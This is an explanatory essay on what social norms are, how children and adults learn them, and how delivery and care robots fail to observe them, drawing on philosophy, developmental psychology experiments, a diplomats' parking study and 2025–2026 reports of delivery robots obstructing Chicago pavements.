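# Holding robots to the social norms of the people they live among

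## What is a social norm, and what does it mean to hold a robot to one?

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow because they believe that others follow it and that others think everyone should. Queueing is a social norm in many countries, and so is keeping one's voice down in a library. People seldom write such rules down. They learn them by living among others who follow them, and newcomers who break a rule usually realise it from other people's expressions. Robots run by artificial intelligence (AI) now work on pavements, in hospitals and in homes, where these rules apply to everyone else, but they have not learned the rules by growing up among people. Engineers, as well as philosophers and psychologists, now ask whether a robot can follow the norms of the people around it and whether it always should.

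Suppose a care robot is spending its first day in the common room of a nursing home, where it carries drinks, fetches blankets and works the television on request. The armchair by the window is empty, but one resident has sat in it every afternoon for six years and nobody else uses it. People queue for the tea trolley but let a man with a tremor go first. Nobody chooses the television programme two days in a row. A robot that parked in front of the armchair, served the nearest person first and changed the channel for whoever asked would break three rules that were not in its instructions.

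### Two definitions and a handshake

What makes the armchair rule a norm, rather than just something that happens every afternoon? The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, answers in terms of what people believe and prefer. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies in S, and prefers to follow it there on condition that they hold two beliefs:

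- an *empirical expectation*: enough people in P do follow R in S;
- a *normative expectation*: enough people in P expect them to follow R in S. Some people need a stronger version of this belief before they conform, namely that the others also want them to follow R and may reward or punish them.

Most of the theory depends on this preference being conditional. A resident who would happily keep to the television rota if the others did will stop after watching them ignore it for a month. The rota can still be a norm on this definition even though nobody is currently following it, because enough people would follow it if they thought the rest did.

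Bicchieri's 2006 definition also restricts S to situations where people's interests partly clash, which game theorists call mixed-motive games. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Players who care only about the payoffs defect whatever the other does. Players who follow a norm of cooperation, and expect the same of their partner, rank mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and being cheated last. For them, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. The tea queue works in much the same way, since everyone gains from having a queue but each person would gain a little more by jumping it.

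Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define a norm without reference to preferences. By their definition, a principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant share of the members hold attitudes that match it, and a significant share know this about each other. The attitudes can be beliefs that one must follow the principle, expectations that others will do their duty, or a readiness to disapprove of those who don't. Gaus (2014) quotes and criticises this definition in a review of *Explaining Norms*.

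Both definitions fit the handshake, though not equally well. On Bicchieri's account, I hold out my hand to a new colleague because I have seen people do this and because I think the colleague expects it. If I lose either belief, I lose my reason to do it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials advised people to stop shaking hands, and anyone who thought the advice applied to everyone had grounds to drop both beliefs. On the account of Brennan and his co-authors, the norm survived if everybody regarded the missing handshake as excused, but disappeared if they came to think that nobody owes anybody a handshake.

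The clash of interests is the awkward part of the definition, because a handshake takes almost no effort and it is hard to see what temptation the norm has to overcome. Bicchieri nonetheless counts greetings as social norms because they have come to signal respect and people resent a deliberate snub. Her shorter 2017 definition, quoted in Lawless's *Social Norms and Social Practices*, avoids the difficulty. It keeps the two expectations and the conditional preference, drops the game, and replaces the population with a "reference network", meaning the people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person who is choosing. That version is better suited to small courtesies, which will account for many of a care robot's mistakes.

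The two definitions classify some unusual cases differently. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, imagine a country where nearly everyone disapproves of urinating in public swimming pools and knows that the others disapprove, yet a great many people do it anyway. They hold that the norm still exists. On Bicchieri's definition it does not, if the offenders would rather carry on whatever anyone else did or expected. If every resident privately finds the television rota silly but believes that the others value it, the rota is a norm on Bicchieri's definition but not on the rival one, because hardly anybody holds the required attitude.

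Gaus sides with Bicchieri, arguing that a definition is worth having if it makes predictions that experiments confirm, even if it gets a few invented cases wrong. This seems right for robots. The residents' beliefs about each other determine what happens when the robot ignores the rota, and will cause an argument even if nobody secretly likes the rule.

Lawless raises a harder objection to both camps. Bicchieri describes mothers in Sierra Leone who feed their newborns as their mothers-in-law think proper. The mothers-in-law's views presumably count because other norms give them that standing. If so, the theory has assumed some norms in order to explain the rest. Lawless wants to start from shared practices instead of individual attitudes. Even without taking that step, there is a practical problem. In the common room, the residents, the night staff and the visiting families may expect different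 things, and "the community" whose expectations make a norm apply could be any of them. Somebody has to decide whose expectations the robot should track, because no definition of a norm settles that question.

### Habits, conventions, laws and morals

Much of what people do in the common room is not a norm. Most residents take milk in their tea, but this is just a widespread preference. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a similar example: many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others stand in line to buy it. Everyone can also share a habit without being obliged to follow it. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, as Bicchieri observes, and would go on wearing them if everyone else stopped.

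Conventions are closer to norms and easier to confuse with them. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others do, whether or not anyone punishes departures. Southwood and Eriksson describe friends who have lunch at the same inn every Friday at noon. Another inn or time would do, but each goes because the others go. Suppose they also loathe obligations, and would stop enjoying the lunch if anyone felt bound to turn up. They would still have a convention, but no norm. This is a good counterexample to a view held by David Lewis, whose 1969 book gave the classic account of conventions. He thought that every convention is also a socially enforced norm, because people think badly of those who depart from it.

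Bicchieri adds that self-interest is enough to keep people following a convention once it is in place, while following a social norm often requires them to give something up. Still, the same behaviour can be a convention for one group and a norm for another. In her example, office workers can choose whether to dress down on Fridays, but a member of a Los Angeles gang who ignores its dress code will be punished. Conventions can also become norms, especially when breaking them hurts other people. Driving on one side of the road solves a coordination problem, but we also blame drivers who recklessly ignore the convention.

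Unlike laws, social norms have no official texts or officials to enforce them, and some are not enforced at all. Both can limit where the robot goes. Safety regulations may require it to keep the fire door clear, while only the residents' expectations keep it away from the armchair.

Moral principles differ from social norms in that, at least in principle, they bind us unconditionally. I have reason not to kill people I dislike, whatever my neighbours do or expect. Bicchieri concedes, with the testimony of concentration camp survivors in mind, that even such commitments can give way. Southwood and Eriksson locate the difference in how people justify the rule. Oxford dons pass the port to the left partly because that is what dons do, whereas Canadians' belief that it is wrong to murder one's parents does not rest on the fact that most Canadians refrain from it. Because the rule against hitting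 people is a moral one, a care robot must not strike a resident even in a home where the staff do.

Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between social and moral norms. Bicchieri counts rules of fairness and justice as social norms because their value depends on most people keeping them. Brennan and his co-authors hold that a rule which rests on social practice cannot be a moral norm, and Gaus objects that this excludes too much of ordinary justice from morality by definition. Breaking a social norm can still be serious. Someone who wears shoes into a Hindu temple breaks a rule that exists only because people recognise it, but Testini (2025) points out that guilt may be the fitting response and that bystanders may be right to blame the visitor.

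### What counts as a sanction

A sanction is any response that punishes or rewards a behaviour, such as a frown, a word of thanks, gossip, exclusion from the card table or a fine. Researchers call it third-party punishment when the person who punishes was not harmed by the breach, as when a resident scolds the robot for blocking somebody else's chair.

People also learn norms from sanctions aimed at others. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) describe someone who tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears of it, but the friend's idea of how prime ministers ought to act changes slightly. Likewise, a new resident who hears someone in the common room scold the robot over the armchair learns the norm about it.

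Researchers disagree about whether a norm needs sanctions in order to exist. Malle and colleagues say a community can have a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce. Leibo and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, define a behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. This definition appeals to engineers because a machine can detect a frown more easily than a belief about other people's beliefs. But it also makes well-kept norms hard to detect. If a household has a norm against sitting in a particular armchair and nobody ever does, a robot may see no sign of disapproval for years.

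Many people also follow norms when they expect no sanction for breaking them. Bicchieri describes a smoker who at first refrains from smoking in public places for fear of a reprimand, and later refrains there even when alone, because they now see the point of the rule. Coming to follow a norm for its own sake is called internalisation.

### Three ways of holding a robot to a norm

These questions arise for robots that move among people who haven't been trained to work with them, such as delivery robots on pavements, care robots, robot receptionists, and the humanoid machines that companies are developing for households. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly direct such robots by turning a spoken request into a series of actions, so the norms a model has learned, such as those about queues and armchairs, also matter. Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they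 too encounter unwritten courtesies, such as letting another driver in. They are a poor template, though, because legislators have written down most of the rules of the road, and nobody has done the same for the common room.

Suppose the robot blocks the armchair. The woman who usually sits there calls the robot rude. Her daughter complains to the manager and wants an apology. The manager asks the manufacturer to change the software. Each of them is holding the robot to the norm in a different way.

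The manager wants *design for compliance*, which means a robot designed to act as the norms of its setting require. That standard can be met in weaker and stronger ways. A robot that halts behind the last person in a queue because its sensors report an obstacle has behaved correctly by luck. Such luck would serve the resident who wants her chair only until somebody moved the furniture. Malle and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that people in the community follow the rule and demand it of one another, and tries to follow the rule for that reason. Normative competence falls between the two. It is the ability to work out from behaviour and sanctions what a community permits and to act on it.

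The resident is *judging* the robot by the norm. Norms are, among other things, the standards by which people assess behaviour. Malle and Scheutz make this point about moral norms in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* This kind of judging requires very little of the robot. It can fail to meet a norm its designers never considered, just as a visitor can be rude by local standards without knowing it.

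The daughter wants somebody to answer for the breach. Southwood and Eriksson think norms serve chiefly to make this possible, by giving people a recognised right to demand things of one another. But a demand needs someone who can acknowledge it, and the robot probably cannot. Bicchieri remarks that it makes no sense to resent a malfunctioning computer, but that it is reasonable to resent the seller who should have known about the fault and kept quiet. By the same reasoning, the daughter's complaint belongs with the manufacturer or the operator, meaning the company or person that deploys the robot and sets how it behaves. Here the operator is the nursing home, which could have told the robot about the chair.

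## How do people absorb norms from those they live among?

Nobody tells new residents about the armchair, just as nobody told the care robot. They see that it stays empty while the other chairs fill up. Someone who sits in it gets a look or a quiet word, and a few weeks later warns the next newcomer. Psychologists have studied each stage of this kind of learning, mostly in young children, who have the most norms left to learn. A child notices a pattern, takes it for a rule, gets corrected, starts correcting other people, and eventually follows the rule even when nobody is watching. The stages overlap, and the last one comes late. Children insist on some rules for years before they follow them when doing so means giving something up.

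### Noticing a pattern

Infants connect fitting in with approval before they can speak. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants’ understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when something surprises them. The infants showed surprise when others disapproved of and excluded an individual who had behaved like everyone else, and when others approved of and included one who had behaved differently. So they expected conformity to bring approval, but this doesn't show that they thought behaving differently was wrong, because pupil widening indicates only surprise.

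According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, a child who understands a norm also understands that people ought to act this way, not just that they happen to, and that the rule applies to everyone who takes part in the activity. Infants see some people pet dogs and others refrain from hitting, and have to work out that only refraining from hitting is a rule.

### Reading the pattern as a rule

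A three-year-old who copies an adult might be thinking "this is how people do it" or "this is how it has to be done", and the copying looks the same either way. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, told the two apart by having someone else do it wrong and watching whether the child objected.

They invented games that no child could have met before. In one, called daxing, an adult put two pieces of wood together to make a bat, then pushed a block across a board until it fell into a gutter. The adult also got the block into the gutter by tilting the board, but treated that as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a hand puppet called Max came in, announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control sessions, the adult presented pushing and tilting as two things you could do with the objects. Max said only that he would show the child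 something, and tilted the board the same way.

The study included 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, and each child saw both kinds of session. The three-year-olds were significantly more likely to protest in the language of rules ("It does not go like this!") when tilting was a mistake. The two-year-olds were not significantly more likely to use such language, but they did protest more on a broader measure of protest that included commands such as "Take the stick!"

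In a second experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues taught 24 other three-year-olds the same game in both conditions and varied only what Max said. The children learned to throw a red and blue block as a die, and to put a block through a hole in a wall only when blue came up. Max then ignored the game and built something with the blocks. The children objected when he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever when he had said he would rather build. His announcement accounted for about half of the variation in protests that used the language of rules, once differences between individual children are set aside. Two-year-olds who played a simpler version also protested more when Max claimed to be playing, but they didn't use the language of rules. By the age of three, then, children can treat a rule as applying only within a particular activity. In the same way, a resident understands that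 the television rota applies to the set in the common room and not the one in her bedroom.

Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children's protest* that protest in this procedure has more than one possible explanation. When Max says he will dax and then doesn't, a child who objects may be complaining about a misused word or a broken promise, and have no view about how daxing ought to go. Silence is also hard to interpret. Children who had stepped in more often during the warm-up tasks also protested more later (a correlation of 0.46), so some quiet children may have noticed the mistake but been too shy to mention it.

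The objection about Max's announcement does not touch a later experiment, in which the puppet said only that he now had the objects. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, divided 48 three-year-olds among three conditions. In each, a woman fished some objects out of her bag, laughed at them, and did something pointless, such as dragging one object towards herself with a hooked stick. For the first group, she caught the child's eye and said "Look!" before she did it. The second group merely saw a stranger do it at the next table. The third saw the stranger do it by accident ("Oops!"). Then the puppet got the same result by a different movement. Each child saw four such episodes, and the researchers counted how many of them drew a protest:

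| | Shown to the child | Done on purpose nearby | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the woman's bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Objects from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The second row comes from a repeat with 48 other children, in which the researchers tried to remove any hint of a rule. An adult found some junk on the child's chair, put it in a rubbish bag, and said there was nothing left to play with. Someone then pulled out an item, such as a damaged snail shell, and pushed it along with a bit of wood. Some children still corrected the puppet for doing it differently.

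These scores are low. Even in the strongest condition, children did not respond to more than half of the episodes, and the count included commands and tale-telling as well as talk of right and wrong. The results don't show that three-year-olds turn everything they see into a rule, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with accidents is more impressive. The children saw the same movement produce the same result but rarely defended it if the woman hadn't meant to do it, so they were taking her intention into account as well as her behaviour.

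They were also wrong, since there was no norm about snail shells. This may be a sensible mistake for a newcomer, because following a rule that doesn't exist usually does little harm compared with breaking a real one, which can lose a lot of goodwill.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Over-imitation, the copying of actions that a task does not need, seems to reflect the same readiness. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first saw it in three- and four-year-olds who had watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied some steps even though they could see that those steps did nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reviews such experiments and reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop a step once they identify it as irrelevant.

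Children who copy a useless step either mistake it for a cause or take it to be part of how the task is done. Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson argued for the second explanation in *Over-imitation Is Better Explained by Norm Learning Than by Distorted Causal Learning* (2011). Most of their five-year-olds did not say that the useless action was necessary, although most did say so of a comparable action that was. In a 2012 follow-up, Kenward had 48 children aged three and five watch an adult perform a task with a needless step, and then watch a puppet leave the step out. Most of the children protested, and some kept protesting after the puppet had succeeded. A mistaken belief about causes does not explain these later protests, because by then the children could see that the step wasn't needed.

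Stefanie Keupp and colleagues (2016) found in *Rational Over-imitation* that preschoolers copied useless actions less when doing so meant a material loss. That makes sense if the children saw the action as a custom, which they could skip when following it meant losing too much, and less sense if they thought the task would fail without it. Language models seem to lack this selectivity. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading the Room* that the models kept copying other agents' pointless habits even when penalized for it.

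Norm learning cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social contact with the person they copied, so they had nobody to please and no group to join. The finding fits a simpler rule of thumb, which is to copy everything at first and drop the useless parts later. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy irrelevant actions more faithfully than preschoolers do, which is odd because adults have a better grasp of cause and effect.

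The dual-process study suggests a way to combine the two explanations. Children imitated helpful and nasty models equally until they learned that the task had more than one solution, and then they favoured the helpful ones. People may copy every step while they know no other way, and choose whom to copy on social grounds once they know of alternatives. If so, over-imitation is evidence of norm learning mainly when the copier knows that the copied step is optional.

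### Being corrected

A learner who guesses rules this freely needs other people to correct the wrong guesses, but their corrections often carry little information. Wynn and colleagues point out that people tend to enforce norms by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without naming the rule. Suppose a new resident sits down in the armchair with a cup of tea during the afternoon news and gets a cold look. The offence could be the chair, the cup or the timing. She can narrow it down only because she has already noticed which chairs people use and where they drink their tea.

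Corrections also teach people who aren't their targets, so Leibo and colleagues define a sanction by its effect on expectations. Given two actions, *a* and *a′*, in some context, a sanction against *a′* is information from other people that changes *a′* from the more likely choice to the less likely one. It need not hurt anybody. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because it excludes a frown that makes the resident hesitate before sitting down anyway.

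The puppet experiments give more evidence about how children correct others than about how being corrected changes them. Schmidt and colleagues treat it as the common view that children learn most norms from adult instruction. Their results show that instruction isn't always necessary, but it could still be important.

### Correcting others

Toddlers first hold particular people to what they have done together. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), an adult taught 18-month-olds a simple action, either as the way "we" do it or as a personal preference. When a puppet then did something else, the infants intervened more often if they had learned the action as a shared one. From about age three, children talk about rules as if they come from no one in particular and apply to everyone.

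Children's enforcement of norms then becomes less self-interested. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a 2026 study of children in the Congo Basin, reviews earlier experiments showing that by the age of five, children invent their own norms in new cooperative games and, in competitive games, object to breaches that would have helped them win. Such objections are hard to explain as annoyance at a spoiled game or as personal preference. Leibo and colleagues note that by six, some children will give something up to punish a person who was selfish to someone else. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast have built a general model of social order around this behaviour, which is called third-party punishment.

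Three-year-olds in many places may be similarly eager to find rules, but as children get older, the rules they enforce depend more on where they grow up. Between about seven and ten, children in different societies increasingly differ in how generously they share, and *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites evidence that differences in fairness norms are in place by the age of nine.

### Feeling bound when nobody is watching

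Children give up nothing when they correct a puppet, but they do when they share stickers or sweets. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, asked children aged three to eight about equal sharing and then gave them the chance to do it. Children of every age readily said that they and others should share equally, but they did not do so until they were seven or eight.

The norm seems to carry more weight in children's decisions as they get older. Weak willpower doesn't explain why the younger children favoured themselves, because they knew the norm and knew they would not follow it. In a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. A child who meant to share and then gave in to temptation would have got the prediction wrong.

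The weight people give a norm can also vary from one moment to the next. The Congo Basin study describes an experiment in which German children aged six to nine shared more when an adult told them to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished. The first instruction made the norm harder to ignore, though it cannot have changed what the children knew about it.

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), by the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel, studies a rare case in which adults lived under a clear rule that the authorities could not enforce. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in Manhattan ignore parking fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. They all parked in the same city and faced the same lack of legal consequences, so differences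 between delegations should reflect something the diplomats had brought with them. Diplomats from countries that score badly on corruption surveys collected significantly more unpaid tickets. Kuwait's diplomats averaged nearly 250 each per year, while those from Norway and Sweden had none.

In 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates. Unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

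The first finding suggests that people keep the norms they have absorbed when they move abroad, and the second that fear of a penalty can outweigh those norms. Both interpretations need some care. Immunity removed the legal penalty, but a Norwegian diplomat with a hundred tickets might still have had to face colleagues or a newspaper in Oslo, so the diplomats weren't entirely unobserved. Their home countries also differed in more than corruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Fisman and Miguel found more violations among diplomats from countries where popular opinion of the United States was worse. And since the study counted unpaid tickets, a diplomat who kept parking illegally but began to pay would appear to have stopped.

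### What happens inside

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes what changes in a person who comes to keep a norm for its own sake. In his account, we begin by judging other people, then notice that they are judging us, and so learn to look at our own conduct as they would. Smith compared society to a mirror, because someone who grew up alone could no more judge their own character than see their own face. In time we stop consulting the actual onlookers, who may be biased or badly informed, and imagine how a fair and well-informed observer would see us. Smith called this observer the impartial spectator. People who judge themselves this way want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and can feel ashamed of something nobody else knows about.

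Smith's account fits the order in which children develop, since they enforce norms on puppets at three and restrain themselves at seven. It also explains how someone can keep a norm despite pressure from the people present, as an honest diplomat in a cheating delegation would have to. It fits the sharing experiment less well. Four-year-olds already judge themselves as Smith's spectator would, because they say they should share equally, but they then calmly ignore that judgement. Smith describes how people reach the judgement but says less about why it starts to outweigh the desire to keep the stickers.

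*Outline of a Theory of Practice*, by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, argues that people absorb a social order through the body and through repetition. The book, published in English in 1977, is based largely on his fieldwork in Algeria. A parent who tells a child to stand up straight, or to hold a knife in the proper hand, also passes on a sense of who defers to whom. Bourdieu called the result a *habitus*, a lasting set of dispositions that lets people improvise suitable behaviour, such as speaking quietly in a library, without consulting a rule.

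Bourdieu's account explains why people often cannot say what their norms are. It also fits the diplomats' first few years in New York, because he expected dispositions to outlive the conditions that formed them. It fits the 98% fall in parking violations less well, unless parking was never part of anyone's habitus. Slow immersion also doesn't explain how a three-year-old learns a rule from watching a stranger handle a snail shell once. Bourdieu could reply that the child has spent three years learning that adults' deliberate actions usually follow rules, and that the stranger supplied one more. That reply is plausible, but it makes the habitus much more like inference than he usually allowed.

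Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson asked why natural selection would produce creatures that internalise norms at all, given that doing so can cost them food, safety or offspring. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization* (2017), they simulated groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a joint effort and whether to punish those who don't. With the notation simplified, each individual tries to maximise

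u = (1 − η)π + ηv

where π is the material payoff of an action, v is the value that the group's norms attach to it, and η, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the individual internalises norms. Somebody with η = 0 cares only about payoffs, and somebody with η = 1 only about the norm. If following the norm has a net material cost c, it follows that a person will comply when

ηv > (1 − η)c.

In an invented example, a diplomat with η = 0.2 and a norm worth v = 10 parks legally as long as the extra trouble of doing so, c, is less than 2.5. Once the city can take the plates, parking illegally becomes more trouble than parking legally, so c turns negative and even a diplomat with η = 0 complies.

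In the simulations, the strength of norm internalisation, η, starts at zero and evolves. Internalisation spread under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only contributing. Most individuals internalised norms to an intermediate degree. A few sacrificed themselves for the group regardless of the harm to themselves, and a few were not influenced by norms at all.

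Of the rival accounts, this one best fits the diplomats' behavior, because it has one term for the norms they brought and another for the penalty. It also naturally describes the sharing experiment, in which older children behave as though ηv had grown. But the model does not explain that change, or how a particular child comes to care about a particular norm. It also concerns collective efforts that benefit the group, whereas the group gains nothing, at least directly, when children defend a useless step in opening a box.

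### Completing the pattern

Leibo and colleagues object to the assumption the equation depends on, that people maximise some quantity. The modeller has to choose the payoffs and the value of the norm in advance, and small changes in those numbers can reverse the result. Leibo and colleagues propose that people act by *predictive pattern completion*, roughly as a language model continues a text. A person retrieves relevant memories, works out what sort of situation they are in and who they are in it, then in effect asks what somebody like them would do there and does it.

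In an example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar but stronger effect, and in many more situations. Alice never compares two quantities of satisfaction. Leibo and colleagues accept that people sometimes weigh costs and benefits, but they regard this as another script that people learn and apply where their community expects it, as economists do at work.

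Their definition of a norm, as behaviour backed by a conventional pattern of sanctioning, depends on this mechanism. People reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent, and would have behaved differently given different precedents. The convention must also have *generic scope*, meaning that it holds across a large group made up mostly of strangers. A custom about one woman's armchair in the common room, known to thirty people, would therefore probably not count as a norm in their sense, although it does on Bicchieri's definition. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the theory, treats families and friends separately. Among them, the history of the particular people matters, and one person's actions can change what is appropriate, as when two friends fall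 into taking turns to pay for dinner.

The theory divides norms into two kinds according to how people hold them. *Explicit norms* are rules that people can put into words, such as laws and proverbs. A newly learned one affects behaviour only when something brings it to mind. *Implicit norms*, such as how close to stand to somebody in conversation, guide people who could not state them precisely. Leibo and colleagues compare implicit norms to the weights of a language model, the numbers that training adjusts, and explicit norms to instructions in its prompt. They explain internalisation as the process by which an explicit norm becomes implicit through enough repetition. They add that implicit norms tend to prevail when the two conflict, and that implicit norms change through repetition, not reflection, and hardly at all through argument.

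Some of the evidence they cite is good, though it also fits Bourdieu's account. People keep to ingrained norms when a second task occupies their attention. In one experiment, by Roger Giner-Sorolla and a colleague, a mental load removed people's justifications for a moral judgement but not the judgement itself, as one would expect if the reasons came afterwards. Expert bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania, do not understand some of the trade-offs in their own designs. When asked why they make a bow as they do, most said things like "it is the Hadza way".

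The main argument for the theory, its simplicity, is less convincing. Leibo and colleagues say that they can explain whatever reward-based theories explain, using a single mechanism and no payoffs. But that mechanism includes everything a culture has taught the person, so much of the complexity has moved into the training. A theory that can reproduce any behaviour, including maximising, is also hard to prove wrong. It could explain why the diplomats changed their behaviour in 2002 by saying that the new penalty entered their context and altered the most likely continuation. If they had carried on as before, it could have explained that too, on the grounds that their implicit norms were too well established to shift.

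The theory is least developed for childhood, as Leibo and colleagues more or less concede. They start from adults who already have a culture and leave open how anyone acquires one. Still, the theory offers a possible explanation for the four-year-old who says that everyone should share equally and correctly predicts that she won't. She holds an explicit norm of sharing, but her answer to the question of what someone like her does in this situation is "keep most of them". If repetition closes that gap, spending a term practising equal division should increase her sharing more than spending a term discussing why it is fair. Adam Smith would presumably have expected the discussion to help too, provided that it taught her to see the division from the other child's point of view.

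## What is different when the newcomer is a robot?

On Monday 31 August 2026, several delivery robots blocked a pavement in Lincoln Park, Chicago. A woman out for a run filmed them, the video spread, and residents complained about blocked pavements, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). In a statement to ABC7 Chicago, the robots' operator, Coco, blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station for the day (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Coco said the robots were moving normally again within minutes and that it had since fixed the routing and added safeguards. It also apologised, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

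Chicagoans had been complaining about delivery robots since at least the previous autumn, when a resident started a petition to pause the city's trial of them. At least 3,600 residents signed it, according to 404 Media. CBS News found that the most common complaint was obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries*, a restaurant worker said that a robot had rammed the back of her leg. Anthony Jonas recounts in Robotics and Automation News (2025) that he needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. Connecticut Public (2026) explains that the flag is at about eye level so that drivers can see the robot crossing the street.

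Early in 2026, two robots, one from Coco and one from its rival Serve Robotics, crashed into bus shelters within days of each other. GovTech describes footage of a robot rolling straight into a glass panel, then edging away with shards falling off its lid. Coco said its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries.

Breaking a bus shelter is a safety failure, and would be one anywhere. Most of the complaints, though, are about robots standing where people want to walk, which is closer to bad manners. None of these reports gives a rate, and the fleets are now large. Serve Robotics (2026) reports an average of 792 robots making deliveries each day between April and June 2026, including some indoors, up from 160 a year earlier. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports more than 3,000 robots, about 300 locations in eight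 countries, and 10 million deliveries. Starship also cites a 97% approval rate among students on American campuses, where many of the passers-by are presumably customers too.

Care robots like the one in the common room are much less established. Landowska, Gomez Bergin and colleagues write in *Embodied AI in Social Spaces* (2025) that most robots have not become a regular part of care settings, despite promising pilots. So pavements and public squares are better places to see how people treat a robot newcomer.

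### What passers-by do

In the autumn of 2022, researchers sent two moving rubbish bins into Astor Place, a busy square in Manhattan, with no sign to explain them. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, analysed 274 encounters with the bins and 65 interviews with people who had come across them. Each bin had a motorised base and a 360-degree camera. Team members sat at the edge of the square and secretly drove the bins by joystick, with instructions to be socially appropriate. This meant not speeding towards people, responding to requests, and perhaps approaching somebody who was finishing a burger.

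People made up manners for the bins as they went along. They waved rubbish at them, whistled, and said thank you. One woman who had already used a bin seemed to give a demonstration for a girl who had stopped to stare. She asked the bin whether she could put her rubbish in, took its approach as a yes, thanked it, and told it to stop hitting its friend. (One bin had been nudging the other to free it.)

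They also wanted to know who was responsible for the bins, whether it was an art project, a prank or a city service, and who would see the footage. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns. One man asked passers-by who was doing this and pulled a bin over after one of them said "I love them". Bu and colleagues assume he thought the bins were surveillance devices, but motor noise drowned out most of what he said. Interviewees mostly liked the bins, but this is weak evidence of their popularity because people who disliked them tended to leave or refuse an interview.

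Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tested whether strangers would help a robot in difficulty. On a university campus in Sydney, a white box on wheels, labelled "on delivery", stopped in front of a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a request for help. Hidden researchers controlled this robot too. Over 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped it 29 times, usually by telling it that it could go ahead. The team's foot-traffic estimates imply that roughly 13,000 people passed, or about 450 for each time someone helped.

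Most passers-by never noticed the robot, so that rate doesn't show that people are unwilling to help robots. Of 21 interviewees who noticed it and walked on, nine hadn't realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty and still left it alone, five of them because it was somebody else's property. One thought it would be "rude to touch it".

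Those five were following a different norm from the one the researchers hoped to see. A person stranded at a puddle is a stranger in need of help, but a robot stranded there may look more like an expensive object whose owner will be back soon.

### Neither side has had the upbringing

McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that the robots too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement. An obvious explanation is that robots have no upbringing. According to 404 Media, a Serve robot in Los Angeles drove under police tape in 2022 and through what officers then believed to be an active crime scene. Almost any adult would have stopped, even one who had arrived in the city that morning, because human newcomers grew up in another community and much of what they learned there still applies.

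Engineers can give robots substitutes for an upbringing. Starship Technologies says that its robots have driven 22 million kilometres and crossed roads some 200 million times, far more often than any child has, and that every crossing feeds a shared learning process. But a company can record whether a robot got across more easily than whether it annoyed the people waiting at the kerb, so the robots may learn much more about traffic than about manners.

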